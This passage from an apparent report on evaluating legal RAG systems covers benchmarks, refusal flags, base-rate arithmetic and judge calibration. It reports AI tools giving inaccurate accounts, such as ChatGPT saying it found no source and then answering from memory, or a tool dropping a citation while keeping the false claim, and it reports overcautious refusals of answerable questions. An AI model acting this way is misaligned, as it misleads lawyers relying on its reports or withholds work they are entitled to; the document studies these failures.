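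Testing with random passages also slightly understates false flags. Adding nine random passages to the supporting passage lowered the share of questions the models tried to answer from 81.2% to 78.5%, while adding nine passages from a search lowered it to between 70% and 75%. A test with random passages would also have put missed flags at 5% instead of about 25%. Even the figures from the search passages may understate the error rates, because the benchmark removed whole topic families, including the closest near misses.

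General tests show the same pattern. In *More Documents, Same Length* (2025), large models did better as the number of random Wikipedia paragraphs grew, but similar retrieved documents seemed to confuse them. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites research in which irrelevant passages from strong search methods caused more mistakes than those from weak ones. A legal team should therefore collect its near misses from its own search and collect new ones when the search improves.

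Good candidates include the neighbouring section of the same statute, the same provision in another state, and a repealed version marked with its dates. For case law, the team can use a similar holding from another case, as Demir did.

### Searches that really failed

Real search failures are messier than edited contexts, so the test also needs examples from the system's own log. If lawyers have marked which document answers each question, a program can automatically label every search that missed that document as insufficient, though some of these labels may be wrong.

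Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this shortcut on 858 questions from conversations about subjects such as law, medicine and computer hardware. They ran four search methods and kept the top five documents from each. A judge model then read the documents and decided whether they supported the reference answer.

| Search method | Missed every marked document | Contained the answer anyway, as a share of those misses |
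|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the latest question | 72% | 28% |
| Keywords from the whole conversation | 35% | 45% |
| Keywords from three expanded queries | 23% | 68% |
| Expanded queries plus semantic search | 18% | 72% |

The shortcut therefore gets worse as search improves, because strong methods often find the answer in a document that nobody marked, such as a near copy, a neighbouring part of the same page or the source for another question in the conversation. In one example about glucose meters, the retrieved document contained the same passage as the marked one, but the shortcut would have rewarded the system for declining to answer.

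The judge model could have been too lenient, so Kochergin and Konovalov checked its labels in other ways. On questions where the judge found an answer in documents that the shortcut had labeled insufficient, Qwen3-4B answered correctly 62% to 67% of the time with those documents and 1% of the time without any. The result also held, in weaker form, on a benchmark where people had marked the relevant passages. About 40% of the two strongest methods' misses on that benchmark still contained the answer.

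Wrong labels can also lead a team to choose the wrong check. With the shortcut's labels, a score from the search itself always seemed to detect insufficient context best, usually the similarity score of the top document. When the labels came from reading the documents, the best detector was a model that read them, although its lead was not significant for the two strongest searches. The difference makes sense because the shortcut records whether the search found a particular document, which the search's own score predicts well.

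Legal collections probably have the same problem, since judgments quote statutes and official guidance repeats them. A lawyer labelling a failed search should read all the passages and check their dates, because the second copy of a rule may be an old version.

### Other kinds of unanswerable request

Missing law is only one reason to decline to answer. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) describes six kinds of unanswerable request and a way to generate them from any document collection. The last column of the table below shows which of the labels proposed earlier applies to each kind.

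| Kind of request | Example | Label in a legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Whether pets are allowed, with no place given | Missing facts |
| Outside the collection | A relevant event newer than the documents | Missing law |
| False premise | The opening date of a resort that does not exist | Sufficient, if the passages correct the premise |
| Nonsensical | Random characters | Separate code |
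| Unsupported format | A photo from a text-only system | Separate code |
| Harmful | Help with a crime related to the collection's subject | Separate code |

To create questions the collection can't answer, the program picks out key phrases from the documents, finds recent news about them and writes a question from an article. It then searches the collection and checks that no retrieved passage contains the answer. A legal team could do the same with judgments or amendments newer than its index. The team should also read the retrieved passages together, because checking them one by one can miss an answer that depends on two of them.

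For the other five categories, a model receives a random passage and the category's definition, writes a request, and explains why the request fits the category. A second prompt checks the result. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 requests for each of two collections and judged that 92% fit their category.

Models handled some of these categories much better than others. On one collection, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of requests outside the collection, 81% of those with a false premise, and only 17% of underspecified ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95%, 94% and 30%. The scores for underspecified requests were low even though a clarifying question or a balanced answer also counted as acceptable. A legal test that only removes passages would reveal little about how the system treats clients who leave out facts, so the team should report each label separately.

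### SearchFireSafety

The largest test of this kind for statutes is SearchFireSafety, which Chae and colleagues published in April 2026. It contains 3,395 multiple-choice questions on Korean fire-safety law. Each question draws on two linked provisions, one of which leaves a detail, such as the definition of floor area, to the other.

GPT-4o drafted 5,091 questions, with instructions to make each one answerable from both provisions together but not from the first alone. The researchers still removed 1,076 questions, about a fifth of the drafts, because the first provision was enough to answer them. They removed another 58 that could not be answered even with both provisions. The other discarded drafts had formatting errors or awkward references to "the text provided".

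Five models answered the remaining questions with no provisions, with only the first provision, and with both. One answer option was that the question could not be answered from the information given. This option was always correct when only the first provision was included.

| Model | Correct with no provisions | Correct with both | Declined with both (false flags) | Declined with one (correct) |
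|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 8.1% | 52.3% |
| HyperClova X 14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 5.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 5.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 4.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 13.4% | 72.1% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the main difference between these models. Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o when given both provisions, but when given only one, it missed 45.6% of the flags, compared with 27.9% for GPT-4o. The drawback of GPT-4o's caution was that it declined three times as many answerable questions as Qwen3-32B. However, it answered only 1.3% of the answerable questions wrongly, compared with 9% to 15% for the other models.

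Chae and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models further on legal text, teaching them to predict the next words of statutes rather than to answer or decline questions. Accuracy rose when the models were given no provisions or both, but fell when they were given only one, so they failed to flag insufficient context more often. The researchers think the training made the models more fluent in law and more willing to commit to an answer. The experiment does not rule out that it also weakened their general ability to follow instructions. Under either explanation, a model's legal training is not a reason to trust its flag.

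The models in the table are older, and newer ones may do much better. But the test makes declining easier than it is in a written answer. The prompt tells the model to choose the "cannot be determined" option when the context lacks the answer, and the list of options repeats it. The first provision also refers to the missing one, so a careful reader can see the gap. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

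### CALRK-Bench

CALRK-Bench (March 2026) starts from questions that people put to the Korea Legal Aid Corporation. In one, a worker whose bankrupt former employer owes them retirement pay asks whether to claim it through the bankruptcy procedure. The model receives Article 475 of the bankruptcy statute, which allows payment of "estate claims" at any time outside that procedure. That article does not settle whether retirement pay is an estate claim, so the model should choose Article 473, which sets out what such claims include.

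Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026), in *CALRK-Bench*, gave each question four options: three further provisions and a statement that no more law was needed. They used three conditions:

- In the sufficient condition (49 questions), the model already has every provision it needs.
- In the partial condition (107 questions), it has some of them.
- In the insufficient condition (123 questions), it has only a provision that courts cite alongside the right one but that does not answer the question.

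To find convincing near misses, the researchers collected 731 provisions that courts had cited together with a correct one. They kept the 370 that led GPT-5 to the opposite conclusion, such as that something was impossible when the correct provision made it possible. Other legal teams could use this method if they can search the citations in judgments.

| Model | Sufficient | Partial | Insufficient |
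|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3% | 65.1% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 100% | 63.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.3% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 32.7% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 87.8% | 65.4% | 71.5% |

Most models did worst in the partial condition. Jung and colleagues suggest that a partly relevant provision prompts the model to fill the gap from memory. They also report that more reasoning tends to lower accuracy in this condition. Accuracy fell for GPT-5 and Qwen but rose by about a point for Gemini.

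Another possible explanation is that reasoning made both models more likely to classify the law they were given as sufficient, which would raise their scores in the sufficient condition and lower them in the partial one. In the sufficient column, Qwen's score rose sharply with reasoning, and GPT-5's also rose. Without reasoning, Qwen has the best partial score in the table, but it also flagged a need for more law in two-thirds of the sufficient cases.

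A model can detect that law is missing and still choose the wrong provision, so the scores don't measure how often the flag is wrong. The benchmark also excludes consultations whose answers cited court decisions, so it doesn't test whether models detect missing case law. The 279 questions come from only 22 consultations. GPT-5's drop of 6.6 points in the partial condition amounts to about seven questions, several of which may concern the same client.

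### Precision, recall and base rates

A flag's recall is the share of insufficient contexts that it catches. Its precision is the share of flags that are correct. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the share of sufficient contexts that get a false flag and $b$ the share of all contexts that are insufficient (the base rate), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a system flags 70% of insufficient contexts and wrongly flags 5% of sufficient ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions at three base rates of insufficient context.

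| | 50% insufficient | 20% insufficient | 5% insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 | 35 |
| Missed flags | 150 | 60 | 15 |
| False flags | 25 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Precision | 93% | 78% | 42% |
| Unflagged answers that lack support | 24% | 7.3% | 1.6% |

A test made of pairs has a base rate of 50%. If the firm's search fails on only 5% of questions, a flag with 93% precision on the test will be wrong more often than right. Lawyers who keep receiving needless flags may start to ignore them. The unflagged answers, however, are much safer than the test results suggested.

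Real base rates vary this much. In Kochergin and Konovalov's experiment, the judge model found no answer in 45% of the contexts from the weakest search and 4.9% of those from the strongest. With the flag above, switching from the weakest search to the strongest would cut precision from 92% to 42%. A manager who watched only precision might conclude the flag had broken, even though the system had improved.

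The base rate also affects the choice of model. If 20% of contexts were insufficient and the SearchFireSafety rates held, 57% of GPT-4o's flags would be correct, compared with 75% of Qwen3-32B's. But GPT-4o would leave fewer unsupported answers among those it didn't flag, at 7.5% compared with 10.7% for Qwen3-32B. The better choice depends on how the firm weighs a needless review against an unsupported answer.

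A firm can find its own base rate by having lawyers label a few hundred searches picked at random from its log. It can then apply the formula to the error rates from the paired test.

### How many questions are enough

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a system rarely misses flags. If a system misses a share $p$ of flags, its chance of missing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For 100 trials and a true miss rate of 3%, that chance is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, so a system with no misses in 100 trials could still have a miss rate near 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 trials without a miss.

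The uncertainty is larger when a system makes errors, as most do. If a flag catches 70 of 100 insufficient contexts, its true recall could plausibly be from 60% to 78%. Five false flags among 100 sufficient contexts are consistent with a true false-flag rate of about 2% to 11%. If 5% of contexts are insufficient and recall is 70%, the uncertainty in the false-flag rate alone means precision could be anywhere from 25% to 63%. A firm whose search usually finds sufficient context therefore needs many more sufficient contexts than insufficient ones in its test.

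These calculations assume independent trials. Ten altered contexts for one tenancy question are closer to one trial than to ten, because a model that misunderstands the question may fail on all of them. The team should use many questions and group the results by question when calculating uncertainty.

### Checking judge models against lawyers

If the flag is a field in the output, a program can count it without a judge model. A team may still want a judge model to read free-text answers, or to label more contexts than its lawyers have time to label.

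Judge models agree much more on some of these tasks than on others. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, four judges labelled 2,400 responses. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.998 on whether a response had answered or declined, but only 0.379 on whether the passages supported the answer. The judges chose the same label for support 84.3% of the time, but most answers were fully supported, so the judges would often have agreed by chance.

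A simple control can show that a judge model is too lenient. Kochergin and Konovalov paired each question with documents from a different conversation, which should almost never contain the answer. Qwen3-14B accepted none of these 858 contexts as sufficient and phi-4 accepted 4.1%, but four smaller judge models accepted 7% to 31%. The control doesn't show whether a model is also too lenient towards documents that come close to answering the question but don't, so lawyers still need to check some of those.

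*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people and the judge label the same sample, then measuring two rates. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. If the true share of correct answers is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$\hat p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

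Chae and colleagues checked their judge in this way on GPT-4o's written answers to real fire-safety questions. The judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were rejections of correct answers. It often rejected answers that gave more detail than the official one. These figures imply a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. When GPT-4o had the right provisions, the judge marked 59% of its answers correct. Correcting for the judge's errors raises this to about 68%.

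The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming this when comparing models. For example, a judge that penalises extra detail will mark a model that writes long answers more harshly than one that writes short answers. A firm comparing two models should have lawyers label answers from both.

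It also matters who checks the judge. In the study by Chae and colleagues, two of the researchers did the checking, with the official answers beside them. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), seven licensed Korean lawyers, working in two groups that could not communicate, labelled 300 legal issues. This made it possible to measure how much lawyers agree with each other, and a judge can hardly be expected to agree with them more than that.

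*AppellateGen* (2026) reports a smaller check in which four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.452 on the predicted outcome category. The paper describes this agreement as substantial, but it is moderate on the usual scale and would be too low for a judge whose labels determine whether a flag is right.

### Auditing the answers without a flag

The random sample of released answers that lawyers check for recalibration can also show how many flags the system misses in daily use.

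Suppose 180 of a month's 1,000 questions are flagged. Lawyers review the flags and find that 140 were right. Recall can't be calculated from the flagged questions alone, so the lawyers also read 300 of the 820 unflagged answers and find 22 without support, or 7.3%. That rate suggests about 60 missed flags among the 820, so the flag caught about 140 of 200 insufficient contexts, a recall of about 70%.

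A small audit can easily miss unsupported answers. If 1.6% of unflagged answers lack support, a sample of 100 has about a 20% chance of containing none of them. With 300 answers, the chance falls below 1%. A firm may also want to read extra answers about deadlines, where mistakes do the most harm, but it should count those separately or give them less weight when estimating the overall rate.

The auditor should judge the question and passages before reading the system's answer, since a fluent answer can make the passages look more complete than they are. Mixing in some flagged questions, with the flags hidden, keeps the auditor from assuming that every context is sufficient. Because the auditor has to judge the exact passages the model received, the log must keep them, along with the versions of the model, prompt and index.

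### Testing again after a change

Replacing one component can change how often a system declines to answer while leaving its accuracy on ordinary questions almost the same. Peng and colleagues give an example for each main part of a RAG system, all using the same collection of general-knowledge documents.

| Change | Correct on answerable questions | Acceptable on unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|
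| Model: GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% to 85.2% | 52.5% to 77.0% |
| Prompt: default to one with instructions on declining | 88.0% to 88.4% | 53.2% to 84.3% |
| Index: OpenAI's embeddings to Cohere's | 88.4% to 88.0% | 49.0% to 54.8% |

Changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent passages in the index, modestly changed the share of acceptable responses but nearly doubled the share of unanswerable requests that the system declined outright, from 30.3% to 58.0%. Before the change, the system asked for clarification more often. If a legal program sends declined requests to a lawyer but asks the client for clarification, changing the embeddings could send lawyers many requests that would previously have gone back to the client.

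A prompt that works well on one collection can also hurt performance on another. The strictest prompt that Peng and colleagues tried lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 88.0% to 74.8% on this collection. On a set of harder questions that need several facts, it lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 16.0%.

Questions with missing facts need particular attention after a change of model or prompt. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites research in which prompts that left out information were twice as likely as complete ones to get worse results after such a change. Irrelevant text can also affect accuracy. When Jung and colleagues placed unrelated Chinese legal questions and answers before the prompt, GPT-5's accuracy in the partial condition rose by up to 4.4%.

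The team should run the old and new versions on the same test questions and examine the cases where they differ. Suppose the new version catches 150 of 200 insufficient contexts and the old one catches 140. If the new version catches 16 that the old one misses, and the old one catches 6 that the new one misses, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20. If those figures were 40 and 30, a split that uneven would occur by chance more than one time in four, so the improvement might not be real.

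Tests go out of date as the law changes. SearchFireSafety reflects Korean law as of 30 April 2025, and an amendment could change the right answer to a question or move a definition to another decree. Each test question should state the date it concerns, and a lawyer should recheck it whenever a provision it relies on changes.

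## What legal research systems do when retrieval fails

SearchFireSafety and CALRK-Bench give the model its passages, so they can't show what happens when a system's own search fails. Studies of complete systems, which search a collection and write a full answer, are closer to what a lawyer sees. But most of these studies count false statements, and they score refusals in very different ways.

### Three commercial tools in 2024

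Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions about US law to three research tools in spring 2024. The tools were Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by in-house lawyers at Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner. The researchers registered their questions in advance, so they could not pick ones that the tools got wrong. The study produced the hallucination rate of 17% to 33% mentioned earlier. According to the researchers, Thomson Reuters refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they had released their first results.

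The researchers graded every response by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. For correct responses, they also checked whether the citations supported the main claims (grounded), failed to support them (misgrounded) or were missing (ungrounded). "Grounded" here requires more than support from the retrieved context. A citation to law from the wrong state counts as misgrounded even if the tool retrieved that law and summarised it accurately.

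Each response gets one of three final labels based on these marks. A response is accurate if it is correct and grounded, hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or a correct answer without citations. The last column below follows from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Accurate, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
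| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 79% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 56% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | about 18% | 62% | about 50% |

Ask Practical Law AI left 62% of the questions without a complete answer, yet about half of its complete answers were wrong, so declining often does not necessarily mean declining the right questions. Many of its refusals may have been justified, since its collection is small. But the "incomplete" label also covers correct answers without citations, and the study did not record whether the retrieved text could support an answer, so it gives neither a missed-flag rate nor a false-flag rate.

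The grading instructions also treat similar refusals differently. They count a response as incomplete if it gives a stock refusal, such as "The sources provided contain no information relevant to the query." If the question has a false premise, "I cannot find any information on this topic" counts as correct, but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" does not. This distinction is sensible because only the first wording makes clear that a search found nothing. But a tool gets no credit for the same honest report when the question has no false premise.

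Vendors had promised that their tools would abstain when necessary as well as answer accurately. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, advertised in 2023 that controls on its CoCounsel tool required it to answer from reliable data "or not to answer at all". The study did not test CoCounsel, which the lawyer in *United States v. Farris* later used for his briefs.

### Failed searches that still produced answers

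The three tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare those documents with the answers. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines moral turpitude, an unrelated term. Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it described a case about deadlines in tax court.

The tool also answered a question about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge, probably because the search matched the name Luther. In all three examples, the search seems to have returned the nearest text, and the tool built an answer from that when it should have raised a flag.

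Magesh and colleagues estimated how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. One hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Law that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A refusal flag could plausibly catch errors in the first two rows, though it would need dates and jurisdictions to recognise law that doesn't apply. Those rows account for at most 43% of Westlaw's hallucinations but up to 85% of those from Lexis+ AI. Many of Westlaw's other errors came from misreading useful text. In one case, the tool attributed a policy on digital property to a court when the opinion was describing the defendant's announcement.

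Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software wrote the text first and then suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law. If so, it removed the citation that could have alerted readers to the problem but left the false claim in place. A program that rejects a citation should also withhold the claim that depends on it.

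The researchers chose hard questions on purpose, and the products have changed since 2024. The rates therefore describe neither ordinary research nor current tools.

### A later test with few refusals

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tests newer products. In July 2025, three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered about 200 US legal research questions, as did lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the responses blind. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, citations for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

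This test doesn't show whether the tools from 2024 have improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing. At least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, which probably makes the published products look better than the market as a whole.

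Each product declined to answer at most 4% of the questions. ChatGPT and Midpage each reported that they could not find the right sources for eight questions, Alexi did so for two, and Counsel Stack for none. Accuracy scores were around 80%, so the products lost far more points through wrong or incomplete answers than through refusals. Vals AI did not label what each search had found, so it is unclear how many of those answers should have been refusals.

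The scoring rewards guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues describe, because a missing response and a wrong answer both get zero for accuracy, but the graders gave partial credit for some explained refusals. ChatGPT gained most from this because it would report that it could not find a judgment or law and then answer from memory, and a program should withhold that kind of reply.

One question was about the limits on US campaign contributions in 2025–2026. All three legal tools found the limits, while ChatGPT suggested official websites instead of trying to answer. ChatGPT's refusal may have been right given the text it had, but a better search would have helped the user more.

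A search can also fail for only part of a question. Another question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer lists Colorado, Maryland and New York, and none of the legal tools found all three. An answer that lists two states can cite both accurately without indicating that a third is missing. Vendors promote this kind of survey, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's promise of "comprehensive reports" covering all 50 states. A useful flag would list every state where the search found nothing, since the state could have no such law or the search could have missed it.

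### Legal RAG Bench: how a refusal becomes an error

Vendors disclose little about how their products work, so other researchers build their own systems and vary one part at a time. For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) wrote 100 questions on Victorian criminal law, each with a reference answer and a marked supporting passage. LegalRewardBench later reused these questions. The collection has 4,876 passages from a guide to criminal charges, and Butler and Butler deliberately worded the questions differently from the passages.

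The researchers combined three embedding models for search with two answering models. GPT-5.2 judged all the answers, including its own. An internal review put the judge's accuracy at 99%.

| Embedding model | Answering model | Marked passage found | Correct | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 77% | 96% |
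| Text Embedding 3 Large | GPT-5.2 | 52% | 76% | 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | GPT-5.2 | 53% | 73% | 82% |

Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, the company that makes the winning Kanon 2 Embedder and paid for the benchmark. They disclose this and have released their data and code, so others can check the result.

Here, an answer counts as grounded if the retrieved passages support it and as a hallucination otherwise. On average, 5.7% of Gemini's answers and 11.3% of GPT-5.2's were hallucinations. The difference comes entirely from the two weaker embedding models, with which GPT-5.2's rates were 13% and 18%, against 4% and 8% for Gemini. With Kanon 2, GPT-5.2 hallucinated slightly less than Gemini (3% against 5%). The two models therefore differ mainly in how they respond to poor retrieval, which the averages partly hide.

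Butler and Butler sort errors in a fixed order:

1. If the passages don't support the answer, the error is a hallucination, even if the answer is correct.
2. If the passages support a wrong answer and the search missed the marked passage, it is a retrieval error.
3. If the passages support a wrong answer although the search found the marked passage, it is a reasoning error.

The paper does not mention refusals, so we must infer their scoring from these rules. Suppose the search misses the tenant's deadline and the model replies, "The passages do not give the deadline." The reply is incorrect because it doesn't match the reference answer of 21 days. But the passages support the reply and the search missed the marked passage, so it counts as a retrieval error, the same label given to an answer of "14 days" copied from a repealed statute. If the judge instead treats the refusal as unsupported,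 it counts as a hallucination. If the search had found the deadline, a refusal would normally count as a reasoning error.

The label "retrieval error" fairly describes what went wrong in the search, but it doesn't show whether the model handled the failure well. With Text Embedding 3 Large, Gemini got 23 questions wrong and gave at most four ungrounded answers. At least 19 of the errors were therefore in retrieval or reasoning, but the published totals don't show how many of those were refusals.

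The context can be sufficient even when the search misses the marked passage. In the same combination, the search found the marked passage for only 52 questions, but 77 answers were correct, and at least 73 of those were also grounded. So in at least 21 of the 48 misses, the model gave a correct answer that the judge considered supported by other passages. Kochergin and Konovalov found the same problem with marked documents in other collections.

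### ClaimRAG-LAW: counting false claims

*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) splits answers into claims instead of grading each answer as a whole. Its dataset, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 317 question-answer pairs. Of these, 149 are in English and cover the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and 168 are in French and cover Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the pairs and one legal expert checked them. The eight systems tested combine two search methods, one based on keywords and one on meaning, with four answering models.

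*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a follow-up on the same answers, reports two rates. The claim rate is the share of an answer's claims that are hallucinated, averaged over all answers, and the answer rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search had a claim rate of 1.5% but an answer rate of 20.1%, because its answers averaged 18 claims. If errors were independent, a 1.5% claim rate would produce at least one hallucination in $1-0.985^{18}$, or about 24%, of 18-claim answers. Answer rates across all eight systems ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%. Most of the affected answers had a single hallucinated claim, which a hurried lawyer could easily overlook.

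The metric counts a claim as hallucinated only if neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages support it. If a model gives the tenant's 21-day deadline from memory, the claim is not counted because it matches the reference answer, even though the system should have raised a flag. The repealed 14-day deadline is not counted either, because a retrieved passage supports it.

Neither paper discusses abstention. A refusal makes no claim about the law, so it would probably count as free of hallucinations whether or not it was justified, and a system that declined every question would get a perfect score. Such a system would score low on the dataset paper's recall measure, which counts how many of the reference answer's claims the response contains. But justified refusals would score just as low as needless ones.

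The follow-up also gives "strict" rates, which count only claims that contradict the evidence, but these are best ignored. They should never exceed the ordinary rates, yet some do. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict answer rate is 16.6% and the ordinary rate is 8.3%. The automatic checker is also poor at finding contradictions. On GDPR claims, it found one of the seven contradictions the expert had identified, and only 2.6% of the claims it labelled contradictory did contradict the evidence.

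### False premises

ClaimRAG-LAW has only 13 questions with false premises. One asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated on none of the 13, but 13 questions are too few to show that it handles false premises well.

A second set of 142 questions, written by an outside legal expert, gives a better test. About 57 of them have false premises (26 on the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 on the civil code). The table pools the two subjects and compares the false-premise questions with about 58 general ones.

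| System | Hallucinated, general questions | Hallucinated, false premises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, keyword search | 33% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search by meaning | 24% | 44% |
| GPT-4, keyword search | 17% | 16% |
| GPT-4, search by meaning | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-5, keyword search | 22% | 32% |
| GPT-5, search by meaning | 16% | 32% |

Five of the six systems did worse on false premises. GPT-5 with keyword search was perfect on the original 13 but hallucinated on 18 of the 57. The study doesn't separate premises that the passages contradict from those they don't settle. Answers to the expert's GDPR questions also contained far fewer claims on average than answers to the original questions (3.8 against 13.5 for GPT-4 with keyword search). Some of those short answers may have been refusals, but the published figures don't show how many.

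### What each study can measure

None of these four tests records both whether the retrieved context was sufficient and whether the system declined to answer, so none can measure how accurate a refusal flag is.

| Test | What counts against a system | Likely score for a justified refusal | Record of what the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | False statements and citations that don't support the claim | Incomplete, or correct if the premise is false | Likely causes of hallucinations only |
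| Vals AI | Wrong answers, weak sources, poor presentation | Zero or partial credit | None |
| Legal RAG Bench | Wrong or unsupported answers | Retrieval error | Whether the marked passage was found |
| ClaimRAG-LAW | Claims that neither the reference nor the passages support | No hallucination | Share of the reference answer's claims in the passages |

A justified refusal could lower a system's score on Legal RAG Bench but improve its hallucination rate on ClaimRAG-LAW. Comparing the headline rates also makes little sense, because the 17% for Lexis+ AI includes wrong answers based on real passages and the 5.7% for Gemini does not.

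*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should examine how each important claim relates to authority, including authority that is omitted or shown to be unavailable. By that standard, an evaluator would check a system's report that its search found no supporting source, and credit the report if it is true.

Legal RAG Bench and ClaimRAG-LAW already record part of what the search found, so both could be adapted by adding only those two labels to each response. The number of failures would still be small. With Text Embedding 3 Large, at most 27 of the 100 contexts lacked an answer, if the judge was right. Even a system that flagged all 27 could have a true miss rate of about 10%.

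### Better search or better refusals

Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval "sets the ceiling" for many legal RAG systems. In their experiment, changing the embedding model moved correctness by up to 20 points, while changing the answering model moved it by only one or two, which could easily be due to chance. Better search also reduced unsupported answers: GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 3% when Kanon 2 handled the search, compared with 13% or 18% without it.

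The conclusion depends partly on the models compared. Both answering models were among the strongest available, so they had little room to differ. On ClaimRAG-LAW, where the models varied more, the choice of model mattered a great deal. The table shows the share of GDPR answers with at least one hallucinated claim. Keyword search retrieved passages containing 82% to 86% of the reference answers' claims, compared with 65% to 67% for search by meaning.

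| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% |

Three of the four models hallucinated less often with the more complete search. GPT-4 hallucinated more often, perhaps because its answers were twice as long with keyword search and so had more room for error. The civil-code results are harder to interpret because keyword search appears to have found about 65% of the needed claims for Llama and Mixtral but 90% for the GPT models, when it should return the same text for every model. Some of the apparent difference between those models may therefore come from the passages they received.

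Suppose a firm's search returns insufficient context for 200 of 1,000 questions, and the firm uses the earlier flag, with 70% recall and 5% false flags. The firm could halve the number of failed searches or raise the flag's recall to 85%.

| Change | Supported answers given | Unsupported answers given | Flags to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 60 | 180 |
| Half as many failed searches | 855 | 30 | 115 |
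| Flag catches 85% | 760 | 30 | 210 |
| Half as many failed searches, but flag catches only 40% | 855 | 60 | 85 |

Halving the number of failed searches removes as many unsupported answers as improving the flag does. It also produces 95 more supported answers and leaves far fewer flags to review, which is a strong reason to improve the search first.

The failures that remain after an upgrade are more likely to be near misses. If the flag's recall fell to 40%, as in the last row, the firm would release as many unsupported answers as before the upgrade, and they would probably be harder to spot.

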